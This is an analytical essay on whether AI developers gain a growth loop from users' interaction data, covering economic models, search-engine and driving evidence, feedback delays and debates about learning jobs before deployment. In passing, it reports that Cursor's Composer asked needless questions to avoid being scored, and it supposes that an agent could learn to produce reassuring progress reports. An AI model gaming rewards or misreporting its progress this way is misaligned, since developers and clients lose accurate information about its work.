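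Finally, the formula leaves out competitors, any lower limit on errors, the delay between collecting a record and improving the product, and the fact that records can become outdated. Economists have built models that include some of these features.

### Data as a by-product of business

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, describe an economy in which firms gather data whenever they sell something. A firm uses the data to predict the best way to run its business, which might mean forecasting demand or choosing a delivery route. The best way, which they call θ, drifts over time, so the firm has to keep learning. Its stock of knowledge, Ω, is the precision of its forecast of θ, or 1 divided by the average squared forecast error. In the simplest version of the model,

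expected quality = Ā − 1/Ω − σ_u²

Ā is the highest quality the firm could achieve with perfect foresight, and σ_u² is randomness that no amount of data can predict. The formula shows why returns diminish. Raising Ω from 1 to 2 improves quality by 0.5, while raising Ω from 10 to 11 improves quality by less than 0.01. Quality never exceeds Ā − σ_u², however much data the firm collects.

Old data also loses value because θ has moved since the firm collected it. Before any new data arrives, next period's stock is

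1 ÷ (ρ²/Ω + σ_θ²)

where σ_θ² measures how much θ changes each period and ρ how much of its previous position carries over. Suppose ρ is 1 and σ_θ² is 0.1. A firm with a stock of 1 keeps 0.91 of it, a loss of 9 per cent. A firm with a stock of 10 keeps only 5, a loss of half. The better a firm's knowledge, the more it has to collect just to stay where it is. The same probably applies to some interaction data, such as records of software whose menus have since changed, though an agent that has learned to balance a balance sheet should not need to relearn it.

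A new firm can get increasing returns at first. Data improves its product, so it produces and sells more, and the extra sales bring in more data. The firm's knowledge follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off when losses of old data cancel out the new. A firm can get stuck at the start, because with little data it has a poor product, sells little and so collects little. It may have to sell at a loss, or give its product away, to gather data. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became profitable.

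The S-shape depends on several conditions, including a sufficiently high price for the product. Under other conditions, diminishing returns outweigh increasing returns from the start. Even when the conditions hold, the S-shape applies to a single newcomer among firms that already have plenty of data. When all firms start with little data and grow together, the economy as a whole has diminishing returns throughout.

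These results are less favorable to continued growth than the formula dD/dt = k·D^(bg), in which records accumulate forever if *bg* is below 1. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model economy, growth from better predictions eventually stops. Growth can continue if firms use data for research and development, because each period's data then permanently improves the product and quality has no fixed ceiling. Farboodi and Veldkamp caution that this version makes sense only if transaction data can help firms discover new technologies.

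Coding agents may give AI companies a way to meet that condition, since the companies do much of their research in code. If records from programmers made a model better at AI research, the resulting discoveries could improve the model in ways that last after the records have become outdated. But a discovery that a researcher makes with a coding agent depends partly on all of the agent's training, so the contribution of users' records would be hard to isolate. Most interaction data from other occupations has no such obvious connection to research.

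The predictions in this economic model also come from a simple statistical forecast. Farboodi and Veldkamp don't try to represent a language model's ability to combine what it learns from different tasks.

*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) instead examines whether learning from customers protects a firm from its rivals. It distinguishes across-user learning, where one customer's data improves the product for everybody, from within-user learning, where a customer's repeated use improves the product only for that customer. Only across-user learning supports the loop described at the start of this section. Within-user learning makes existing customers less willing to leave, because a competitor would have to start again, but gives new customers no reason to join. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations,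 which would be closer to within-user learning.

In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, Hagiu and Wright argue that customer data usually doesn't give a company an unbeatable lead, contrary to common belief. They say the advantage depends on the shape of the learning curve. If a product learns nearly everything useful from its first thousand customers, a rival can catch up by finding a thousand customers of its own. A leader's advantage lasts longer when additional data still helps at a very large scale.

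A feedback loop can keep a leader in front without speeding up anyone's progress. In a study comparing search engines, Klein and colleagues summarise a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which user data makes it cheaper for a firm to improve its product. In the model, the largest firm can quickly copy any improvement a smaller one makes, so the smaller one stops investing. The leader can then invest less too, and the loop produces a monopoly and slower innovation.

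### What clicks did for search engines

Search engines have run this loop for more than two decades. Each click on a search result gives the search engine evidence about which page answers the query. The loop became a central issue in *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case in which a federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly.

A document from the later part of the case, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, describes the loop in five steps. More user data improves search results. Better results attract more users and make each search more profitable. This attracts advertisers, whose spending raises revenue. Google can spend that revenue on improvements and on paying companies to direct searches to it, both of which bring in more users. The document also states that Google uses user data in every step of the search process.

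Only the start of this loop concerns what the search engine learns from data, and the rest depends on money. Revenue from a popular AI product can likewise pay for more chips and researchers, which will improve the model even if the company never trains on customers' records. So when a company has both the most users and a very good product, we can't conclude that the users' data made the product good.

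Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, separated the effect of data from the other causes. They worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, in April 2020. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries using from 0.1 to 100 per cent of its records of past clicks. Human assessors rated the results for about 500 of these queries without knowing which search engine or how much data had produced them.

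For popular queries, the quality of Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20 per cent of its data, and the results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all of its data. People typed each rare query only about once a week on average, but together these queries made up 74 per cent of all searches in the sample. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones.

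Klein and colleagues think their test understates the value of data. They didn't retrain the algorithm on the smaller amounts, and they reduced all the click counts in proportion, which avoided the random noise of a truly smaller sample. But Cliqz was tiny compared with Google, so its results show that a small search engine needs more data on rare queries but don't measure how much a very large one gains from more.

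Other studies also find that returns fall as clicks accumulate. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (Liu, McAfee and colleagues, 2017) followed new queries that received 1,000 to 2,000 clicks within a year. Ranking quality improved by only about 2 to 3 per cent over that time, and the fastest learning came early. A query that people type once a week would take about 19 years to reach a thousand searches, so even the early gains can take years for rare queries. The type of data also matters. *The Effect of Big Data on Recommendation Quality* (Schäfer, Sapi and Lorincz, 2018) found that search results improved much faster when the search engine also had information about the individual user.

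None of these studies shows whether better results then attract more users. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied Google and Microsoft's Bing to test both whether more data improves results and whether better results attract users. Using Bing's internal logs, they estimated how the click-through rate, a standard measure of relevance, improves for new queries as Bing collects more data. The relationship was logarithmic, so each doubling of the data adds the same amount. They predict that Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent if it had Google's data. Bing has 11 per cent of the market they model, so Google's data would add at least three doublings, each worth at most about 0.4 percentage points.

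To measure how users respond to quality, the researchers recruited 2,354 people who search the web on desktop computers. They paid some of the Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks. For a random subset of this group, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results, putting the best match at the bottom of the page. People noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share of their use fell by only 3.4 percentage points (standard error 2.9), so the true effect could be anything from zero to about 9 points.

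Reversing every page of results is a far larger change than a 1.3-point change in the click-through rate. When Allcott and colleagues simulated the two links together, neither feedback from data nor giving Bing all of Google's click data changed market shares much. They call this part of their work speculative because it needs strong assumptions. The court also described Google experiments suggesting that making its search results significantly worse would cost it little revenue.

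Trying Bing had a much larger effect. Many people had stayed with Google partly because they had never tried Bing. Of the Google users who accepted payment to switch, a third kept using Bing when they later had a free choice, many because they found it better than they had expected.

Klein and colleagues believe that small search engines can't compete unless large ones share data, while Allcott and colleagues expect little from sharing. Both could be right if more data helps a newcomer like Cliqz a lot but helps Bing, which already has plenty, much less. Similarly, an AI company entering a new occupation might gain a lot from its first records of that work, while a company that already has records of millions of coding sessions might gain little from another million.

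The comparison between search and AI has limits. People use a free search engine out of habit, whereas a business that pays for an agent may test several before choosing one. That would make *g* higher for agents than for search. A better agent can also take on work that people used to do, so its use can grow without taking customers from a rival. Still, the search estimates show that a company can have a huge number of users, learn from all of them, and get only a weak loop.

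### Cars that record their drivers

Carmakers can do something similar with a driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. They can record the moments when drivers take over, retrain the system on those moments and send the new version to every car.

Tesla has had by far the largest fleet of this kind, with more than a million cars on the road by the early 2020s. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, had only hundreds of vehicles then. Yet Waymo began offering the public rides without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, and at first an employee sat in the passenger seat of each car.

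The size of the fleet therefore didn't determine who was first, but the two companies were attempting different things. Waymo's cars carried lidar, which measures distances with lasers, and drove only in areas the company had mapped in detail. Tesla wanted a system that used cameras and could work on almost any road, which is harder. Its data may have helped it catch up since, and we can't infer from the order in which the companies started whose system was more capable in late 2026.

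Driving also shows why many records can contain relatively little new information, since most hours on a motorway resemble hours the company has already recorded. A large fleet is more useful for finding rare events, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, just as Google's size helps it most with rare queries. But a recording of a rare event shows only what one driver did, and a developer may need a simulation to find out what would have happened if the car had braked earlier.

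### Did users' records drive recent gains in AI?

The most convincing test would be to train the same model twice with equal amounts of computing, once with interaction data and once without, and compare how well the two versions work and how many people choose to use them. None of the largest AI developers appears to have published such a comparison for its main models.

Meituan's customer-service model is the best example of a model improving greatly through training on records of its own use. But people choose a food-delivery service mainly for reasons other than customer service, so there was no obvious way for a better model to bring in more users, whose records could then improve it further.

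Echo also had a clear gain, but it apparently came from better selection of records, since the number of samples stayed fixed. Dong and colleagues had far more records than they had the computing power to learn from, so they limited their test of using more samples to Python. A company in that position would not improve its model by attracting another 10,000 users until it had more chips or a more efficient training method.

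Cursor is in a similar position. Jackson and colleagues began work on live training after the volume of text that Cursor's models process had grown 10 to 100 times. They report improvements of around 2 to 3 per cent in users' reactions. The two figures come from different periods and measure different things, so they don't give a value for *b*. But if records of use were the main cause of Cursor's progress, its live training should have produced a larger improvement. Cursor reported a much larger gain for Composer 2 without describing any live training.

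The two main explanations of earlier progress, better-chosen web text and growth in computing power, each account for the gains they cover without any contribution from users' records. But records may have helped in ways these explanations miss, by showing developers what to fix, as they did for NVIDIA's assistant. If a company uses its logs to choose the right 10,000 practice tasks, the improvement will look like a result of simulation. This benefit probably has steep diminishing returns, because a company can learn that its agent ignores instructions from far fewer than a million complaints.

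Anthropic's history also suggests that a company can build strong programming models without training on customers' chats, since its models were already among the best at programming before it began to do so. Interaction data may still have mattered, because Anthropic could have trained on its own engineers' sessions during that time. But those sessions would have come from a few thousand employees, and the number of sessions did not depend on how many customers Claude had.

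## How long does each turn of the loop take?

In the formula for the feedback loop, a record improves the product as soon as it exists. In practice, an employer first has to adopt the product, an agent has to finish a task, and someone has to find out whether the work was good. The developer then has to collect the record, filter it, train on it and release a new model. Cursor completes these last four steps in hours, but few companies outside coding could, and the earlier steps can take months or years.

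### Adoption by employers

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in any part of the business in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent at the start of October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then reworded its question to ask about "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, which Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The next two surveys gave 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people. Figures from before November 2025 are much lower, but the Bureau was then asking only about AI used in "producing goods or services".

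Half of American businesses will be using AI in about three years if the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or in about 21 months if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Businesses have recently been fairly good at predicting their own adoption six months ahead. According to TechInformed's summary of a working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, just over 20 per cent of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

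Large employers are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. In Willison's average of six surveys, about 41 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026.

A firm can count as an AI user and still produce very few records. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Much of that use is probably chat, which leaves no record of anyone carrying out a task.

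The use of agents is a better guide. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey. At organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent of respondents said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 per cent. The highest share for any single function was in IT, where 12 per cent of all respondents reported scaling agents. A company that has adopted agents may therefore be using them in only one or two departments, and a developer that wants records from the others would still have to wait.

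The wait for adoption mostly happens once in each occupation, but a developer faces the other delays every time it wants to learn from a new version of its model.

### A coding edit and a three-month project

Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, and Cursor can release a retrained version about every five hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so Cursor could complete about 1,750 training cycles a year. Suppose an agent instead works on projects that each take three months, such as preparing a company for an audit. Even if the developer learned the result and retrained the model instantly, it could complete only four cycles a year. With some invented but plausible delays after the project ends, it would complete fewer than three:

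| Part of the delay | Edit in Cursor | Three-month project |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | A short session | 3 months |
| Learning the outcome | Within an hour | 1 month |
| Collecting, filtering, training and releasing | About 5 hours | 2 weeks |
| Possible cycles in a year | About 1,750 | 2.7 |

Two weeks may be optimistic for the last stage. Tencent's team spent five months refining how it extracted training examples from code completions, and NVIDIA's team gathered three months of ratings before it looked for faults. Companies that have already built their pipelines can go faster, but few have published how long it takes them.

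Cursor can complete about 650 times as many cycles as the developer of the audit agent, but it won't make 650 times as much progress. Each five-hour update probably changes Composer very little, and one finished project may teach a model more than a day of small edits. Short cycles do let developers correct mistakes sooner. When Composer started asking needless questions to avoid being scored, Cursor could change the reward and see the effect on the next versions within days. If the audit agent picked up a similar habit, its developer might take four months to discover it and another four to learn whether the fix worked.

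### Longer tasks and rarer feedback

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but more informative as agents take on longer tasks. Suppose a programmer reacts to ten of an agent's edits an hour. Over a 500-hour project, she gives the agent's developer 5,000 reactions. If the agent does the same project alone and she then accepts or rejects the result, the developer gets only one. That one may be more accurate, because she could have kept all 5,000 edits and still ended up with a program too slow for her customers to use. Only a judgement of the finished program would show this.

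A single verdict on thousands of steps doesn't show which of them mattered. A developer that reinforces every step of a successful project will also reinforce the detours and lucky guesses. It needs many finished projects to tell the useful steps from the rest, and each project takes months. Written comments help, because a client who explains why she rejected a report tells the developer much more than one who only rejects it.

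### When can agents finish long tasks?

Developers can't collect many records of agents succeeding at long tasks until agents can do such tasks. The usual measure of this ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR cautioned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with the tasks it had. The same model's 80 per cent horizon was about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

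*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update of November 2026. METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. But the best recent models reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

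Independent researchers trust the trend more than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make a horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

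Agents also do worse on real work than on METR's tests. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents completed its own researchers' tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. Naam estimates from the company's data that its agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests. His figure for Google is nine minutes. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's comes from how task length is defined, because METR times generally skilled people, and someone who already knows the codebase may be up to ten times faster. Naam thinks the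 gap is too large for this to explain fully.

A three-month project takes a person about 500 hours. The 50 per cent horizon would have to double five times to grow from 16 hours to 500, which would take 20 months at the recent rate of one doubling every four months. Growing from three hours, roughly the length of real task that OpenAI's agents complete about half the time, would take about two and a half years. Both estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the tasks anyone has measured, and agents would still fail at half of these projects.

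Developers will have some records before then. An agent can do parts of a project while a person plans it and fixes its mistakes, and the log shows how the parts fit together. But it won't show an agent recovering from its own bad decision in the second week, because the person would have stepped in.

METR's horizons measure how long tasks take people, and an agent may be much faster. If a three-month project consists entirely of writing software, an agent that can do it might finish in days, and the developer could run far more than four cycles a year. The delay stays long when the project has to wait for other people or events. An agent can draft an insurance policy in a minute, but the insurer may not learn for years whether the price was right.

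### What delay does to growth

Delay matters most when the loop is strong. In the loop model without delay, records grow exponentially if *bg* is exactly 1, at a rate *k*. Now suppose the product's current quality depends on the records the company had some time ago, because it needed that long to learn from them. If the delay is τ, then

dD/dt = k·D(t − τ)

where D(t − τ) is the number of records at the earlier time. To find the growth rate, suppose D grows as exp(*rt*). Substituting this into the equation gives r·exp(rt) = k·exp(r(t − τ)), and dividing both sides by exp(*rt*) leaves

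r = k·exp(−rτ)

The growth rate, *r*, appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer has to find it by trial. For example, with *k* = 1 a year and a delay of one year, *r* is about 0.57, because exp(−0.57) is about 0.57. The table compares this loop with one ten times as strong.

| Delay | *r* when *k* = 1 | Time for records to double | *r* when *k* = 10 | Time for records to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
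| None | 1.00 | 8.3 months | 10.0 | 25 days |
| Six months | 0.70 | 11.8 months | 2.65 | 3.1 months |
| One year | 0.57 | 14.7 months | 1.75 | 4.8 months |

A delay of five hours would leave *r* at 0.999 when *k* is 1, so Cursor can ignore it. A delay of a year cuts growth by 43 per cent in the weaker loop and by more than 80 per cent in the stronger one. With that delay, making the loop ten times as strong only triples the growth rate. A company that waits this long for outcomes may gain more from learning them sooner than from collecting more records.

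The evidence from search engines suggests that *bg* is usually below 1. If so, growth in records slows over time even without a delay, and a fixed delay becomes less important as the years pass. The delay still postpones each improvement, which matters to anyone predicting when an agent will become good enough for a particular job.

### Can developers shorten the wait?

A developer doesn't always have to wait until a project ends to train on it. Reed describes preparing for weeks to play Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes around twelve hours, and finding that by about the fifth minute his plans no longer match what is happening. He uses this to show that preparation can be a poor substitute for practice, but it also suggests that he can learn that a plan was bad before the game ends. In the audit project, an experienced accountant could review the agent's list of missing documents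 after a week, and the developer could train on her corrections immediately.

This works if the reviewer can recognise a good intermediate step. A chess master often can, because chess players have seen how millions of positions turned out. In less familiar work, somebody has to wait for some final results to check whether the early judgements predict them. AI reviewers would be cheaper, but they are weakest where developers would most need them. Newsroom America reports that on METR's new tasks, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a developer trains an agent on early judgements that turn out to be wrong, the agent will get better at producing reassuring progress reports.

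A thousand copies of an agent can work on a thousand projects at once and produce a thousand records after three months. This gives the developer more varied examples and makes it easier to separate skill from luck. The copies can also try different approaches, so the developer may need fewer rounds to find a good one. If the copies start on different days, finished projects will arrive every day.

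But each finished project still began three months earlier, with the model that existed then. If the developer changes the model in response to the first results, it has to wait another three months to see how the changed model's projects turn out, however many copies it runs. Reed argues that AI can only find the problems it needs to learn from through interaction with the real world "in serial time", meaning one step after another. Parallel copies also can't make a court rule sooner or give a shop two Christmas seasons in a year. Sometimes the copies interfere with each other. If a thousand agents tested sales pitches on the same hundred buyers, the main effect would be that the buyers stopped answering.

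An agent can also learn during the project by keeping notes. If the accountant explains on Tuesday how the company classifies leases, the agent can write down the rule and apply it on Wednesday. The memory system that Tablan and colleagues tested on banking tasks learned this way between conversations. This avoids the delays of training and release, but the agent still has to wait for a result before it can learn from it. Its notes may also help only one client unless the developer has permission to use them more widely.

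### Work that changes while records accumulate

In a footnote, Reed credits Herbie Bradley with the idea that the mix of tasks in the economy may shift in response to AI itself. Once agents handle routine insurance claims, for example, the remaining staff will deal mainly with disputes, and dishonest customers will learn what the agents fail to notice. A developer that trained on last year's claims would have a good model of work that fewer people now need done. The same problem applies to records that companies try to collect in advance, because the next tasks worth automating may not take shape until the previous ones have been automated. A developer may therefore have to deploy its AI to find out what those tasks are.

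There are early signs that the mix of work is changing. In the McKinsey survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. Some work has presumably shifted from choosing and negotiating with suppliers to specifying and maintaining programs. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through the bank's training programme. Among those using AI, the share that used it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in 2026, while the share using it to write marketing material fell from 74 to 65 per cent. These businesses aren't typical, and the figures measure what people ask AI to do, which can change even if their jobs don't.

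Records become more outdated the longer they take to reach the model. If records of some task lose half their value every year, one that takes four and a half months to reach the model has lost about 23 per cent. If the work changes faster and records lose half their value every three months, it has lost about 65 per cent. Even at that faster rate, an edit that Cursor trains on within five hours loses less than 0.2 per cent.

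### Forecasts that start from coding

Many forecasts of rapid AI progress extrapolate from coding and AI research. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR recently reported that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and that the use of AI in research could account for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration instead.

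Even if AI did cause most of the acceleration, we can't assume the same acceleration for work with slower feedback. Suppose an agent needs 20 rounds of trying something, learning the result and retraining before it is good at a job. That takes about four days if each round lasts five hours, but seven and a half years if each lasts four and a half months. AI researchers who worked twice as fast could halve the two weeks of filtering and training in each longer round, but that would save only about five months in total.

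A forecast for a particular occupation therefore needs an estimate of how soon employers find out whether the work was good. Customer service is fairly close to coding in this respect, since many customers complain the same day, and Meituan has already put its agent through five rounds of training on the agent's failures. Employers find out much later in underwriting, construction management and drug development. A forecast that assumes all non-coding work will follow coding after the same lag would probably be too slow for customer service and too fast for underwriting.

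The number of rounds matters as much as the length of each one. A model that had already learned most of an underwriter's job from textbooks, simulations and related work might need only one or two rounds with real policies, so a delay of several months would be tolerable.

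## Can AI learn most jobs without first being deployed in them?

If a model could start underwriting with most of the skill already learned, slow feedback from real policies would matter much less. Forecasters disagree about whether this is possible. Forethought's Tom Davidson thinks automated AI research could produce a much better way of learning, and that AI using it would then master most work in competitive industries within about a year. Reed thinks that, outside coding, AI will get good at work only as fast as companies put it to use. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, also thinks deployment is essential, but he expects explosive progress once models can learn directly from it. Mechanize builds simulations where models can practice until then.

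They don't all have the same level of skill in mind. Reed argues against the idea that automated research would quickly lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of mental work. An AI that kept accounts as well as an ordinary bookkeeper would fall far short of that but could still take over the bookkeeper's job.

### Reed's premises and Davidson's answer

Reed's argument has five steps:

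1. Almost every skill has to be practised.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have no data that would give a model that practice.
3. Better sample efficiency can't help where the data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap. Developers can't tell whether success in a simulation is real, and some of the necessary information arises only when people deal with each other in a market.
5. The data will therefore come from deployment, or from AI companies rebuilding parts of the economy themselves.

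He calls the alternative a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI systems improving themselves in an isolated data centre would score higher and higher on tests without getting much better at work outside it.

Davidson accepts that the data is missing. He expects developers to scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. He then expects a software intelligence explosion inside data centres, and thinks AI will learn thousands of other jobs only after that, from data about those jobs. So he doesn't claim that a model could learn nursing or underwriting without any contact with the work. He and Reed mainly disagree about whether deployment has to come before the large gains in ability or can quickly follow them.

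### Does practice at one task help with another?

Reed's evidence for the first premise is how uneven AI's abilities are. Models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law, and still lose at noughts and crosses. He also points to Mechanize, where one engineer spends about a week building an environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed reasons that if practice on one task carried over widely to others, developers wouldn't have to fix failures one at a time. He admits that he may be underestimating reinforcement learning, but says AI companies have had more than a year to show that it generalises well.

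Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, draws a similar inference from the fact that developers pay to train models to make PowerPoint slides. Automating AI research doesn't require this skill, so developers apparently don't expect models to learn such skills on the job soon. This is weak evidence, because a company can sell a model that makes good slides today even if it expects models to learn such skills on the job in three years.

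Patel has a better argument about skills specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently. A person learns the task from a few remarks by a colleague, and Patel doubts it would be worth building a separate training pipeline for every such task.

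Davidson replies that people confuse the transfer of a trained network with the transfer of a learning algorithm. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master either game. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Evolution shaped human learning for survival on the savannah, and people now use that ability to learn string theory. Davidson concludes that a sample-efficient learning algorithm developed on digital tasks would probably work for other jobs too, even if the network it produced did not.

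This largely answers Reed's point about uneven abilities, which concerns trained networks. But Davidson's examples show less about how quickly AI can learn. AlphaZero had to play Go against itself a huge number of times, under rules that always determined the winner. Transformers needed large new collections of images to learn about images. These algorithms transferred to new domains, but they needed a lot of data in each one. Only the human example combines wide transfer with learning from little data.

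The evidence about trained networks mostly favours Reed. Davidson himself says that generalisation from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited. *State of play of AI progress* says that generalisation sometimes happens but is hard to track, and that each further task is becoming more expensive to solve. In Kongsilp's simulations, training mostly on airline tasks even made a small model worse at telecom tasks, though a result from a model that small is weak evidence about the leading ones.

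A better test would use reinforcement learning to train a strong model only in coding and mathematics, then measure how much it had improved at another skill, such as accounting. Neither Reed nor Davidson cites an experiment like this. If the model improved little, that would be evidence against transfer by the trained network, but not against Davidson's main claim. Testing that claim would require comparing how quickly different learning algorithms pick up accounting from the same small set of records.

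### How little data could a better learner use?

A more efficient learner would at least need fewer records of each job. Collecting millions of records for every job could take years or decades, but Davidson thinks a few months could be enough if AI learns as efficiently as an apprentice.

He sees four ways to get there. Developers could improve the algorithms that train a model from scratch, though he is unsure this would be enough, because it is unclear how much sample efficiency has improved so far. They could have AI turn a small amount of real data into much more synthetic data. They could search for an entirely new approach. Or they could improve in-context learning, in which a model learns from material in its current session without changing its parameters. He thinks this would probably require models to keep notes in what researchers call neuralese, which consists of internal representations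 instead of words.

In-context learning has shown the clearest recent progress. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that the amount of text a model can handle at once has grown about 30-fold a year, and that leading models are getting much better at using that text. Very long sessions will still be slow and expensive without better hardware and algorithms.

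People show that efficient learning is possible. Transformer observes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's cars needed. But those 20 hours follow about sixteen years of learning how objects and people move. Pretraining might give an AI a similar foundation for office work, but pretrained models don't yet learn a new job as quickly as people do.

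Reed doubts that an isolated AI could find such an algorithm. He thinks it would need a diverse set of real problems to judge which of two candidate algorithms learns better. Davidson suggests addressing this by developing a method on one set of digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and awkward government computer systems. Researchers would keep revising the method until it transferred well, using a few real-world tasks as a further check.

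This procedure is plausible for jobs that resemble those tests. It would work less well if every test had an automatic score, because researchers might choose an algorithm that learns quickly from scores but poorly from a client's vague complaint. They could include vague feedback from their own colleagues, but that would cover only a few occupations.

Davidson also concedes that missing data would slow the software intelligence explosion itself. Models are good at today's AI research partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about current techniques. When AI invents a new technique, nobody has written about it yet, so AI may be worse at using it than the old one. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". Better data will also be harder to produce once models surpass the best human experts, because developers can no longer improve the data by copying those experts.

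He argues that these problems would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months (the numbers are invented). If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. He would be surprised if the data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

Davidson accepts that a shortage of computing power could also very plausibly prevent an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that limited computing power cuts the effective returns to research by a factor of about three, which would leave them too low for progress to keep accelerating. Davidson's one-year forecast starts only after the explosion, so it gives no date for the automation of most work and doesn't apply if the explosion never happens.

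Reed sees an earlier obstacle too. He told Transformer that AI research includes skills people learn only through experience, such as running huge computing clusters and producing the chips in them. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, developers would need months of recordings, and the first attempt to train on them would fail. AI companies can record their own researchers, as Davidson notes, but they would need TSMC's agreement to record its engineers.

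### Can a simulation provide the practice?

Mechanize expects progress to depend on simulations that cover a whole job. For example, a simulation for infrastructure engineers, who keep a company's servers running, should test whether a system survives failures, resists attacks and copes with growth. Besiroglu and colleagues say current coding tools often produce software that falls short of these standards because their makers rewarded them mainly for passing simple tests. They don't say how many better simulations the economy would require or when developers might finish building them.

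Reed objects that high scores in a simulation may not mean much. He cites evidence that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. Developers would have an even less reliable test of whether an AI can run a restaurant. Reed credits the writer Scott Alexander with the idea that the only informative test would be to have the AI open a restaurant and see how it does.

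Mechanize's approach partly avoids this problem, because its experts have seen what succeeds in practice and can reward it. This should help most with jobs that people already do well, and less when AI goes beyond what any expert can judge, which is the case Reed cares about most. Davidson thinks developers can still make progress there, since checking an answer is often easier than producing it and a model can produce better examples by thinking for longer. This argument is convincing for mathematics, but less so for a ten-year business strategy, which is hard to check in advance.

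According to Transformer, sceptics also see a circular problem, in that models can't create realistic practice for messy work until they understand it, and can't understand it without data from it. The phone-app experiment in *Trace2World* suggests a way around this problem, because checking the simulated apps against recordings made practice in them more useful on real phones. A small amount of real data may therefore support a large amount of simulated practice, at least for software whose behaviour can be recorded.

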